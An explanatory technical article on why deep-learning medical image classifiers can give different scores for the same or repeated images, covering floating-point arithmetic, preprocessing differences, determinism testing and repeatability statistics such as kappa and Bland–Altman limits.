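# Determinism and score stability of deep-learning image classifiers in medical diagnosis, and how to regression-test new versions

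## What a diagnostic image classifier computes and four ways its score can change

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that takes a medical image and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for a condition such as breast cancer or cervical precancer. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn their own rules from large sets of labelled images. A clinician who acts on the score has reason to ask whether a second image, a second computer or the next software update would have produced the same one. Sometimes they would not. Lemay, Hoebel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout*, show two photographs of one precancerous cervix from the same visit. Their classifier scored the first 0.01, a confident "normal", and the second 0.98, a confident "precancer".

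An image is classified as positive if its score is at or above a decision threshold, and negative otherwise. Any threshold above 0.01 and up to 0.98 puts these two photographs in different classes, so no sensible threshold would have made their classifications agree. The researchers picked this extreme pair to illustrate the problem, but disagreement was common. The same kind of model put photographs from one visit in different classes for 23% of patients in the cervical test set.

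### From pixels to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and preprocessing puts every image into the same form before the network receives it. In the cervical study, a separate detection network located the cervix and supplied a box for cropping. The software then resized the crop to 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers across three colour channels, and scaled the pixel values to run from 0 to 1. This step can introduce differences between two photographs of the same patient, because shifting the box by a few pixels changes the value at almost every position in the grid.

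The model itself was a DenseNet121, a convolutional neural network with 121 layers. The FDA, the United States regulator of medical devices, describes this type of network in its glossary of digital health terms. Small filters slide over the image and pick out edges, textures and curves, pooling layers condense the results, and the stacked layers build up larger patterns from smaller ones. Each filter consists of weights, numbers that multiply the input. After the last layer the network adds up the features h that it has extracted, each with its own weight w, plus a constant b. The sum is the raw output, or logit:

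z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

A logit can take any value, negative or positive. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 and so produces the score s:

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5. (A model with three or more classes computes one logit per class, and a related function, softmax, turns them into shares that add up to 1.)

Solving the formula for z gives z = ln(s / (1 − s)), which converts the scores of the two cervical photographs back to logits. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a logit of about −4.6 and a score of 0.98 to about +3.9. The sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so a modest change in the logit can change the score a lot near 0.5. Adding 1 to the logit raises a score of 0.50 to 0.73, but a score of 0.98 only to 0.99. This steepness does not explain the gap between the cervical scores, because their logits are themselves 8.5 units apart.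 The cause must therefore be in an earlier step, either in the network's features or in the photographs.

A score of 0.98 means that 98% of women with that score have precancer only if the scores have been calibrated, that is, checked against observed outcomes and corrected, as Desai, Befano and colleagues (2021) explain in *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening*. Commercial products add their own scales. Transpara, a program for reading mammograms, sorts examinations into risk groups from 1 to 10. Of the examinations that its version 1.7 put in group 10, only 5.4% had a cancer that screening found, according to Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. People also cannot assume from a score that the image was usable. Desai and colleagues point out that, without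 a separate quality check, the cervical program returns a prediction even for a photograph that no one could recognise as a cervix.

### Training and inference

The weights come from training. The cervical model started with weights from an earlier training run on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The training program then fed in labelled cervical images, compared each score with the label and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error. It went through the training images 75 times. The usual measure of error for a binary classifier is the cross-entropy loss, which equals −ln(s) for an image with the condition. The loss for an image of a precancerous cervix is 0.02 if the score is 0.98 and 4.6 if the score is 0.01.

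Inference applies the finished weights to a new image without changing them. A locked model keeps the same weights until the manufacturer releases new ones. The FDA glossary contrasts this with continual learning, in which a model takes in new data over time and may then return a different output for the same input. With a locked model, it is clear which weights produced a given score, and this information is necessary for tracing a change in score to its cause.

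Developers divide their images into a training set, a validation set for comparing settings during training, and a test set held back until the end. Lemay and colleagues split the cervical data 65%, 10% and 25% by patient, so that no woman had photographs in both the training and test sets.

### Thresholds and measures of accuracy

The decision threshold is chosen separately from the model. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a study of how radiologists read mammograms with AI support, used a program that scores each of the four standard views from 0 to 100 and keeps the highest score for the whole examination. The study used a threshold of 40, which came from an earlier study that had matched the program's specificity to that of the average screening radiologist. Another team using the same software could have chosen 30 or 50 and would then have classified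 some examinations differently.

Four measures of accuracy recur throughout the field:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whose result is positive.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whose result is negative.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.)
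- Recall rate is the share of screened people whom a screening programme calls back for further examination.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ProFound AI, a commercial program, on 22,673 mammograms from Swiss screening. Screening had found 115 cancers among these women, and another 15 were found within a year. The sum of sensitivity and specificity was highest at a threshold of 23 on the program's scale of 0 to 100. At that threshold, ProFound AI flagged 109 of the 130 cancers, a sensitivity of 83.8%, and its specificity was 81.8%. It flagged 18.6% of all mammograms, whereas the screening radiologists had recalled 3.1% of the women, so recalling everyone above the threshold would have meant six times as many recalls.

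The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on any threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but it also means that scores can change without affecting the AUC. If an update added 2 to every logit, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but an image that used to score 0.30 would now score 0.76 and cross a threshold of 0.5.

The figure also depends on which cases go into it. Larsen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.976 for Transpara version 2.1 when only cancers found at screening count as positive, and 0.928 when they add interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The choice of images matters too. Desai and colleagues describe a cervical classifier whose AUC was 0.94 on the validation set and 0.86 on test images not used in its development.

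None of these measures shows whether one patient would get the same result twice. A model's sensitivity can stay exactly the same even if the model misses different patients.

### Four comparisons

"The score changed" can describe four quite different events, and a test for one of them may reveal nothing about the others.

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What varies | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
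| Same image file, same model | File, weights, software | The run, and possibly the computer | Determinism |
| Near-duplicate images, same model | Patient, visit, camera, weights, software | Position, lighting and focus, hence the pixel values | Repeatability |
| Same image file, retrained model | File, network design, often the training images | Weights | Churn |
| Same image, new version or changed equipment | The file, if only the software changed; the model, if only the camera or scanner changed | Weights, network design, preprocessing or imaging device | Freedom from regressions |

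Determinism means that the same file, model and software always give exactly the same score. Desai and colleagues compare the requirement to a thermometer that shows a consistent temperature when the same person uses it again, and they ask for "virtually identical outputs", which is slightly less strict than determinism. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic can make repeated scores differ, normally many decimal places in.

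Repeatability concerns new images of an unchanged patient. *EQUIP-RPT* (2026), a framework for evaluating quantitative imaging, defines it as agreement when imaging is repeated under identical conditions, soon enough that the true value can be treated as constant. A cervix does not become precancerous between two photographs at one visit, so any difference between their scores is error. Small movements of the body or camera change the pixel values even when a person sees no difference. In *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping*, the classifier assigned two photographs, taken at the same visit with the same model of phone, to the same one of three classes for 79% of women.

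A toy classifier shows how a model can be fully deterministic and still unrepeatable. Its only input is the average brightness x of the centre of the photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, and it computes the logit z = 200 × (x − 0.50). The threshold on the score is 0.5. Photograph A has a brightness of 0.48, a logit of −4 and a score of 0.02. Photograph B, taken seconds later with the lamp slightly closer, has a brightness of 0.52, a logit of 4 and a score of 0.98. The two differ by about ten of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which few people would notice. Rerunning the model on the same photograph would always give the same score, but the small change in the lamp's position changes the woman's result.

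With a multiplier of 10 instead of 200, the scores become 0.45 and 0.55. They are close together but still on opposite sides of the threshold, so the size of a score difference and the disagreement rate (the share of pairs that fall in different classes) need to be measured separately. A model that returned 0.30 for every image would be perfectly deterministic and repeatable but useless for diagnosis, because it could not distinguish between images.

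Like the toy, the real cervical model had no deliberate source of randomness at inference, because its design had no dropout layers, which switch off parts of a network at random. The difference between the photographs probably caused the jump from 0.01 to 0.98.

Retraining means running training again to get new weights, possibly with the same network design and images. Training usually involves random starting values for some weights and a random image order, so two runs seldom end with the same weights. In the toy classifier, a second run might produce z = 180 × (x − 0.53). Photograph B's score would then fall from 0.98 to 0.14 and its class would change, even though the file is identical. Overall accuracy may hardly change, since two models can each find 90 of 100 cancers but miss different ones. Churn is the share of cases that the two models classify differently, whether or not either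 is right. Lemay and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so their 23% measures disagreement between images, not churn.

A new version can change more than the weights. Larsen and colleagues ran the same mammograms through Transpara 1.7 and 2.1. According to the manufacturer, the newer version has a changed architecture, training images from more mammography vendors and breast centres, and a different way of sampling the data. One woman's four-millimetre cancer moved from risk group 5 to group 10. Because the images were the same, the whole change came from the software, and in her case it was an improvement. An update can also cause a negative flip, which is a case that the released version (the one now in use) gets right and the candidate version (its proposed replacement) gets wrong. A regression test checks whether a change has broken behaviour that worked before. This use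 of "regression" is unrelated to statistical regression, which fits a line or curve to data.

A different imaging device can change a classifier's scores by changing the images, even when the model stays the same. Blum and colleagues used one version of ProFound AI to score mammograms from three devices. The median score was 10 on the Siemens device, 8 on the GE device and 3 on the Philips device, and the best thresholds were 37, 30 and 16, respectively. At the common threshold of 23, the program flagged 23 of the 35 cancers imaged on the Philips device; at a threshold of 16, it flagged 27. Each device had imaged different women, so differences between the women could explain some of the gap. But after adjustment for age, breast density and medical history, the average Philips score was still roughly ten points below the other two, which makes the device the more plausible explanation.

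Scores can also shift when a program moves to a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a trial deployment of Google's mammography program at 12 British National Health Service sites. The data distribution there differed enough from the earlier study's that the threshold needed recalibration.

If a clinic installs a new software version and a new camera in the same week, it cannot tell from its daily scores which one changed them. Running stored image files through both versions isolates the effect of the software. Isolating the effect of the equipment requires imaging the same patients with both devices and scoring all the images with one version. This is easy with photographs but hard to justify with X-rays, because every extra exposure adds radiation.

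## Getting the same score from the same image file

Comparing two versions on stored image files works only if each version gives the same file the same score every time. Locking the weights does not guarantee this, because the computer may add the same numbers in a different order, or the software around the model may turn the same file into slightly different pixel values. Changing the order of addition tends to move a score by less than 0.00001 in single precision, the usual number format for neural networks. Differences in pixel values often have a larger effect. For example, a different JPEG decoder can turn one correct classification in a hundred into an error.

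### Why the order of addition matters

Single precision (FP32) keeps 24 binary digits of a number, or about seven decimal digits. Near 10⁸, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. The result of a sum therefore depends on what the computer adds first:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, so grouping the terms differently can change the result. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, about 13.163 and 0.2 in two different orders. The single-precision sums differ only in their last digits, but they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. After conversion to a 16-bit format, one sum is 23.391 and the other 23.375.

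A classifier computes such sums constantly. The DenseNet121 in the cervical study has 1,024 features in its last layer, so each logit is the sum of 1,024 products and a constant. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units, splits the products among parallel threads and then combines the partial sums, a process called parallel reduction. Thirty-two partial sums of 32 products may round differently from 64 partial sums of 16, but either arrangement gives the same answer every time if the order of combination stays fixed.

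Atomic operations can remove that guarantee. An atomic addition lets many threads add to one shared total without overwriting each other, but they add in whatever order they finish. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) measured the resulting variation in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Across 10,000 runs on one type of GPU, only a handful of operations gave varying results, and their average relative variation never exceeded about 5 parts in a million. These operations include transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image, and operations that add up values by index. A standard DenseNet needs none of them to score an image.

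The same researchers then measured a whole network. It was a graph network, which sorted 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects using the citations between them, and its only nondeterministic step was an indexed addition. They used two measures of variability. For two output arrays A and B with D elements each, the mean relative difference is

V = (1/D) × Σ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ| / |Aᵢ|

and the count variability is the share of elements that are not exactly equal. They created 1,000 models under each of four conditions:

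| Training | Inference | Mean relative difference | Share of output values that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic | Nondeterministic | 2.63 × 10⁻⁶ | 12% |
| Nondeterministic | Deterministic | 4.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| Nondeterministic | Nondeterministic | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% |

In the second row, which is the relevant one for a locked model, identical weights still gave different outputs, but only by a few millionths. An image classifier without indexed additions should vary less than this on a single machine, as the exact reruns described below suggest.

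### Batches, algorithms and hardware

A GPU library usually has several algorithms for the same convolution. Some frameworks time them when the program starts and keep the fastest. If another job slows the GPU during this timing, the framework may choose a different algorithm than it did at the previous start, and so add numbers in a different order. The score for an image file can therefore stay identical until the program restarts and then change slightly.

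Batch size can also affect the score. Servers process several images together to keep the GPU busy, and the library's choice of algorithm depends partly on the shape of the batch. A patient's score can therefore depend on how many other images arrived at the same moment. The most direct measurements come from text classifiers. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 of them, set aside 22 that barely beat guessing, and varied the computing set-up while keeping the weights and texts fixed. Rerunning a classifier with an identical set-up reproduced every logit bit for bit. In single precision, changing the batch size changed no predicted class in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001.

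The result was very different in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps only eight binary digits. Changing the batch size moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring scores are 0.00000006 apart in single precision, 0.0005 apart in the other common 16-bit format, FP16, and 0.004 apart in bf16. Rounding errors of that size can add up across layers. But 56.7 points was the extreme case. The design closest to an image classifier, a network with a classification layer on top, gave every input the same label in bf16 as in single precision. The largest effect in the study came from padding texts to different lengths, which has no counterpart when software resizes every image to the same grid.

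With eight-bit integers (INT8), the software represents each value as a whole number multiplied by a scale. Some programs recalculate the scale for every batch, so other patients' images directly affect this patient's score. At a batch size of 256, this effect changed about 3.7% of labels in the most sensitive type of text classifier. Kasa and colleagues removed this effect by fixing the scale in advance.

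Batch effects can become large in image-generation models. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures that six models generated alone and in a batch, using the same prompt and random seed. Exact reruns were again bit-identical, but batching changed every picture in almost every configuration. One exception was HiDream-O1, whose pictures stayed identical in bf16 and INT8 at batch sizes up to 32 but all changed in an 8-bit floating-point format. These models feed their own output back into the network dozens or hundreds of times, so early rounding differences grow. A classifier makes a single pass, so its scores should change much less. Even so, identical reruns at one batch size do not show that a classifier's scores will be the same at another.

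The same image file can also get a different score on another type of GPU. GPU types differ in memory and number of computing units, so libraries divide the work differently. Srivastava and colleagues point out that settings which force deterministic operations work within one GPU architecture but not between architectures. The software version matters too, because the version of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, determines which libraries and routines run (*TOPLOC*, 2025). *The Integer Alibi* (2026) cites work by Schlögl and colleagues in which the choice of CPU instructions changed a network's outputs. Large disagreements between manufacturers' hardware appear to be rare. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 87,840 models that ran on every platform tested and found output discrepancies for 0.2% of them on AMD hardware and 0.4% on Intel hardware.

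*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers on medical images when run on one GPU and when split across two or four. The models included ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. An optimiser searched for slight alterations to each image, at most 0.03 per pixel, that left the single-GPU answer correct but made the multi-GPU answer wrong. It succeeded for 21% to 27% of images. Many images can therefore be altered slightly so that the answer depends on the number of GPUs, but these figures don't show how often unaltered images change class. The study measured disagreement on unaltered inputs only for text questions. Running the most sensitive layers in higher precision reduced the two-GPU success rate for ResNet-18 to zero, which suggests that low precision was the main weakness.

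### From the file to the pixel values

Changing an image's pixel values before they reach the network can alter the score far more than adding numbers in a different order inside it. One brightness level out of 255 is a difference of about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 65,000 times the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers just above 0.5.

JPEG decoding can produce such differences. A JPEG file stores blocks of the image as sums of cosine waves, which the decoder turns back into pixels. Some decoders use a faster approximation, so two decoders can return different pixels from the same file. *SysNoise* (2023) measured how much accuracy image classifiers lost when steps like this differed between training and use. The results below are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which had 76.39% accuracy when the steps matched.

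| What differed from training | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| JPEG decoder | 0.98 |
| Resizing method | 0.75 on average, 1.69 at worst |
| Colour conversion | 0.09 |
| FP16 instead of FP32 | 0.00 |
| INT8 instead of FP32 | 0.06 |
| Rounding rule in a pooling layer | 1.24 |
| All combined | 3.95 |

A loss of 0.98 points means that at least 98 images in 10,000 went from right to wrong, and more if any went from wrong to right. Even with the 0.00 loss for FP16, some images may have changed class. ImageNet has 1,000 everyday categories, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to a two-class medical model, but the ranking is informative. Decoding and resizing reduced accuracy much more than halving the precision did.

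Two programs can also use the same name for different calculations. In a separate *SysNoise* experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with bilinear resizing from the image library Pillow scored 76.6%, but it scored 75.3% with bilinear resizing from OpenCV, another library. When Pillow shrinks an image, it averages over a wider area, whereas OpenCV's default blends only the four nearest pixels. A specification that says only "resize: bilinear" is therefore not enough to reproduce a score.

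Changing the image's proportions can be even worse. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports on a model that measures head circumference in ultrasound images. With the same images and weights, the mean absolute difference was 49.45 mm when the software squeezed each image into the required shape, and 16.59 mm with letterboxing, which keeps the proportions and fills the edges. Squeezing flattened the heads, and the model underestimated the size of every one.

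Hospital scans need more preparation than photographs. Most arrive as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images, and their stored numbers must be converted into the values a radiologist would view. *MIRROR* (2026) lists three necessary steps: applying the file's rescale slope and intercept, then selecting an intensity window, and finally inverting images marked MONOCHROME1 in the header, which would otherwise look like photographic negatives.

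A different window can greatly change what the network receives from the same file. Suppose a CT pixel has a stored value of 1,064, with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1,024. It represents 40 on the Hounsfield scale of CT density. A soft-tissue window from −160 to 240 turns this into 0.50, while a lung window from −1,350 to 150 turns it into 0.93.

Changing the order of the preprocessing steps can also change the pixel values the classifier receives. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) scales each image so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest 1, then reduces it to 8 bits and resizes it. For example, an image might have values from 0 to 3,000, plus a metal marker in the corner with a value of 4,000. A pixel of 1,500 becomes 0.50 if the software crops out the marker before scaling, but 0.375 if it scales first.

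These steps are often not part of the locked model. In the repository that *MHub.ai* (2026) describes, 20 of 30 medical imaging models expect a format other than DICOM and leave the conversion to the user. As a result, two hospitals can install the same weights but write different converters.

Converting the model to another framework can also change its arithmetic. *Scalpel* (2025), a study of software for cars, traced some inconsistent outputs to settings that no longer matched after conversion, such as how a convolution pads the edges of an image. The pooling entry in the table above is another such mismatch. When ResNet-50 halves a layer 112 positions wide, one rounding rule gives 56 positions and the other gives 57, and the extra strip changes everything computed after it.

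### Testing for determinism

A team can find most of these problems with a fixed set of files, called the reference set, and a procedure that separates image preparation from the network.

1. Pin the software and hardware. Record a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of the weights, the GPU type and driver, and the exact versions of the framework, GPU libraries, image decoder and resizing library. Keep a copy that someone can rebuild. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, audited the models on their hospital platform and found that several weight files were missing and that some programs would not build cleanly.
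2. Force deterministic operations. In PyTorch, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` selects deterministic versions or stops with an error where it knows of none, and `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` turns off the race between convolution algorithms. Put the model in evaluation mode, since dropout left on would make the scores random. Switch off TF32, a GPU shortcut that lowers the precision of nominally single-precision work. *EigenAI* (2026) warns that deterministic settings cover only some operations, so the remaining steps are still necessary.
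3. Fix the batch size. A batch of one is simplest. If the clinic needs larger batches, fill incomplete ones with blank images so that the shape never changes.
4. Run the reference set twice in a row, again after a restart, and then on every machine that will score patients. Save the pixel array that enters the network, the logit and the unrounded score.
5. Compare the pixel arrays first. If they differ, the cause is in decoding or preprocessing, and there is no point in examining the network yet. If they match, compare the logits and scores bit for bit, then find the largest score difference and count the class changes.

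Some differences are visible in the logits but not in the scores. If a logit moves from 10.000 to 10.001, the score rises by only 0.00000005 and may not change at all in single precision. The reference set should also include images with scores close to the threshold, because a random sample may contain none.

No single tolerance suits every comparison. These are reasonable starting points for a model that runs in single precision:

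| Comparison | Pixel arrays | Largest score difference | Class changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine and settings | Identical | 0 | None |
| Other batch size or GPU type | Identical | 0.00001 | Only for scores within 0.00001 of the threshold |
| Other decoder, resizing, window or number format | May differ | No general tolerance | Test as a candidate version |

The zero tolerance in the first row is realistic because Kasa and colleagues and Conde and colleagues got identical results in their reruns. The 0.00001 in the second row comes from batch-size tests on text classifiers, so a team should confirm it on its own model and on each GPU type. A larger difference is a reason to look for a hidden change in precision or algorithm before loosening the tolerance.

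### When the score lies on the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an image scores 0.500004 when processed alone but 0.499998 in a batch of 32. The difference is 0.000006, which passes the test above. Both scores would appear as 0.50 in a report, but the first is classified as positive and the second as negative.

An image with score s can change class only if |s − t| ≤ δ, where t is the threshold and δ is the largest change in score that the computing set-up can cause. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 2 images in 100,000 fall within this band when δ = 0.00001, and 800 do when δ = 0.004, the size of a single bf16 step. Real scores are not evenly spread, so a team should count how many of its own fall within the band.

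Rounding the score before comparing it with the threshold does not help, because it only moves the boundary. If the software rounds to three decimals, 0.499502 becomes 0.500 and is positive, while 0.499498 becomes 0.499 and is negative. A better rule is to rerun every score inside the band on one fixed reference set-up and use that result. Kasa and colleagues tested a version of this rule on low-precision text classifiers. It caught all 44 label changes in held-out data and required rerunning 22% of the predictions. In single precision, very few images would need a second run because the band is so narrow. The rule makes the answer consistent, but a score of 0.500004 is still no better evidence of disease than 0.499998.

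### The cost in speed

Deterministic operations can be slower, by widely varying amounts. In the graph network of Shanmugavelu and colleagues, inference took 3.92 milliseconds with the deterministic operation and 2.17 without it, or about 80% longer. On one NVIDIA GPU, the best deterministic method for plain parallel sums was 0.2% slower than the fastest nondeterministic method, and on another it was about 5% slower. On an AMD GPU, a deterministic method was the fastest. In tests by Kasa and colleagues, routines that give the same result at any batch size added almost no time for single inputs but made large batches take 1.3 to 1.5 times as long.

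These delays hardly matter when patients are scored one at a time. The platform of Kadoury and colleagues usually checks for new examinations every 60 seconds, and two of its heart models then need 4.2 seconds on average. Even an 80% slowdown would add less than four seconds. The delays matter more for a laboratory that rescores a large archive, particularly if it also gives up batching. It may reasonably use a faster set-up for the archive, as long as nobody mixes those scores with the clinical ones.

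## Measuring score changes between repeat images of one patient

Once a model gives the same file the same score every time, any difference between its scores for two photographs of one patient must come from the photographs. A team can measure these differences by taking repeat images of many patients and scoring them all with the same locked model. It doesn't need a biopsy or any other diagnosis, because it is only checking whether the scores agree. But it does need to collect the images carefully, because scores for three photographs from a one-second burst will usually agree better than scores for three photographs where the nurse repositions the camera each time, and repositioning is closer to what happens when a clinic retakes a photograph.

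### Designing the study

Measuring score changes requires at least two images per patient. In *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping*, nurses took three photographs of each woman's cervix with a Samsung Galaxy J8 phone. Taking a third image reduces the total number of images needed to estimate the average error. 50 patients with three images each provide 100 independent differences from 150 images, while 100 patients with two images each provide the same number from 200. But the three-image design covers half as many patients, so it is more likely to miss large jumps in score if they affect only a few people.

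If the team counts a patient as inconsistent whenever any two of her images get different results, taking more images also raises the chance that she is counted. Suppose each of a patient's images has a 10% chance of a positive result. Her chance of being counted as inconsistent is 18% with two images, 27% with three and 41% with five. Comparisons between studies are fairer if each study uses one fixed pair of images per patient. The Zambian researchers compared the first two photographs and found similar results for the other two pairings.

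A repeatability study keeps the device and, ideally, the operator the same. Reproducibility is agreement when one of these changes, for example when another nurse takes the photograph or the clinic buys a different phone. To measure it, a team needs at least two images of each patient under each condition. Otherwise it can't separate the effect of the new phone from the differences that occur between any two photographs. If the sources of error are independent, their variances add up:

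σ²(total) = σ²(repeat) + σ²(operator) + σ²(device)

Suppose that scores from repeat photographs taken by one nurse with one phone vary around the patient's average with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that changing phones adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.08. The combined standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.08²), or 0.094. If the errors are normally distributed, the two scores would differ by less than 0.14 in 95% of pairs from the same phone, and by less than 0.26 in 95% of pairs from different phones.

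A repeatability study on one device can also miss a classifier's failure on another. The Zambian classifier had learned from images from other cameras and could hardly distinguish between the classes in the phone's photographs. The researchers had to retrain it with photographs of 40 local women from each class before they measured its repeatability.

If a team discards blurred photographs, its results apply only to clinics that discard them too. *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) tested skin-cancer classifiers on a set of images that dermatologists also assessed. The set included only the one or two images that best represented each lesion. This allows a fair comparison with dermatologists, but it leaves out poor photographs that a clinic would have to score. Collecting pairs from old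 records could instead include too many poor photographs, because staff may have taken the second image because the first was bad. A team should therefore report how many patients and images it excluded and why, and set the rule for choosing pairs before it sees any scores.

The unit of analysis should be the patient, not the image. A patient with ten images contributes 45 possible pairs, while a patient with two contributes one, so weighting all pairs equally lets a few patients dominate the result. Treating images as independent also makes the study look larger than it is. A validation of the cervical classifier in six countries, described below, had 1,669 images of 580 women. If scores from the same woman have a correlation of 0.9, these images give an estimate of the average score about as precise as one image each from 620 women would. To calculate a confidence interval, the team can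 repeatedly draw patients at random with replacement, keeping all of each patient's images together, including images of different moles in skin-lesion studies.

### Counting class changes

The Zambian classifier sorts photographs as normal, indeterminate or precancer (which includes cancer). Its results for 920 women with two photographs each were as follows.

| First photograph | Second: normal | Second: indeterminate | Second: precancer | Total |
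|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 377 | 67 | 15 | 459 |
| Indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 | 264 |
| Precancer | 8 | 19 | 170 | 197 |
| Total | 441 | 261 | 218 | 920 |

The disagreement rate between the two photographs is:

D = (67 + 15 + 56 + 33 + 8 + 19) / 920 = 198 / 920 = 21.5%

The other 722 women (78.5%, which the study gives as 79%) are on the diagonal and had the same result twice. Most disagreements were between neighbouring classes, but 23 women (2.5%) had one normal result and one precancer result.

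The choice of photograph changes the decision for 75 women (8.2%) if the clinic treats only those with a precancer result, and for 146 (15.9%) if it also acts on indeterminate results.

An overall agreement rate can also look reassuring because most people in a screening programme are healthy. Here, 377 women had a normal result on both photographs, and they account for more than half of the agreement. Results for the 245 women with a precancer result on at least one photograph are more informative. Only 170 of them had it on both, so for the other 75 (31%), the result depended on which photograph the nurse used.

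The test set had 998 women, but the researchers left out 67 with no photographs from this phone and 11 with only one, leaving 920. Six of these 11 had a precancer result on their only photograph, compared with 21% of the women in the table, which suggests that women with missing photographs may differ from the rest. Even if all 11 counted as disagreements, though, the rate would rise only from 21.5% to 22.4%.

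Some agreement would occur by chance. If the second result had nothing to do with the first, but each class remained as common as it is in the table, 37.1% of the women would still have the same class twice. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement the classifier achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the Zambian table, this is (0.785 − 0.371) / (1 − 0.371) = 0.66. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This version treats a move from normal to precancer as no worse than a move from normal to indeterminate. Weighted kappa gives larger moves a larger penalty:

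κ(weighted) = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of women in row i and column j, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance (the row total times the column total, divided by 920), and wᵢⱼ is the penalty. With linear weights, the penalty is 1 for neighbouring classes and 2 for a move between normal and precancer. The total observed penalty is 175 × 1 + 23 × 2 = 221. The numbers expected by chance are 375.2 women in the cells for neighbouring classes and 203.2 in the two cells for moves between normal and precancer, which give a total penalty of 781.6. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 221/781.6 = 0.72, as the study reports (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.76).

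Quadratic weights, which raise the penalty to 4 for an extreme move, give a kappa of 0.78 for the same women. This table can yield 0.66, 0.72 or 0.78 depending on the weights, so a kappa reported without them is hard to interpret.

Kappa also depends on how common each class is. For example, two groups of 1,000 patients could each have 20 patients who change between positive and negative, ten in each direction, giving both a disagreement rate of 2%. If the first group has 490 patients who are positive twice and 490 who are negative twice, its kappa is 0.96. If the second has 10 who are positive twice and 970 who are negative twice, its kappa is 0.49. The low kappa does point to a real problem, because only 10 of the 30 patients with any positive result in the second group were positive both times. But a drop in kappa between two studies may just mean that the second had fewer sick patients.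 Publishing the full table avoids this confusion because readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

### Measuring the size of score changes

Classes conceal how far the scores moved. A Bland–Altman plot shows this directly, with one point per patient. The horizontal axis shows the average of the two scores and the vertical axis the difference between them, d. The 95% limits of agreement are

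d̄ ± 1.96 × SD(d)

where d̄ is the average difference and SD(d) the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between these limits.

Limits of agreement can be wide even when few patients change class. In one test, 169 patients with lung nodules had two chest radiographs a short time apart before surgery, with no visible change between them. A deep-learning program gave each radiograph an abnormality score from 0 to 100. The median difference was only 1 to 2 points, but the limits of agreement were about ±30 points, so the same patient could plausibly have scored 70 on one radiograph and 45 on the other. At a threshold of 46, 15 patients (8.9%) had one positive and one negative result. Surgeons later removed a nodule from every patient, so the negative result was a miss in all 15 cases. Scores varied more when the nodule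 was hard to see or had a small solid part. The group included no healthy people, so these figures don't show how often a second radiograph would cause or remove a false alarm.

A single pair of limits also assumes that scores vary by about the same amount across the whole scale. This is rarely true of classifiers. The Zambian researchers combined the three class probabilities into one score from 0 to 2:

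score = 0 × p(normal) + 1 × p(indeterminate) + 2 × p(precancer)

The differences were smallest near 0 and 2 and largest around 1. This pattern is partly arithmetic. Two scores that average 0.1 can differ by at most 0.2, because neither can be below 0, whereas two scores that average 1 can differ by as much as 2. A single pair of limits for all patients will therefore be too wide for clearly normal cases and too narrow for doubtful ones, where the classification is most likely to change.

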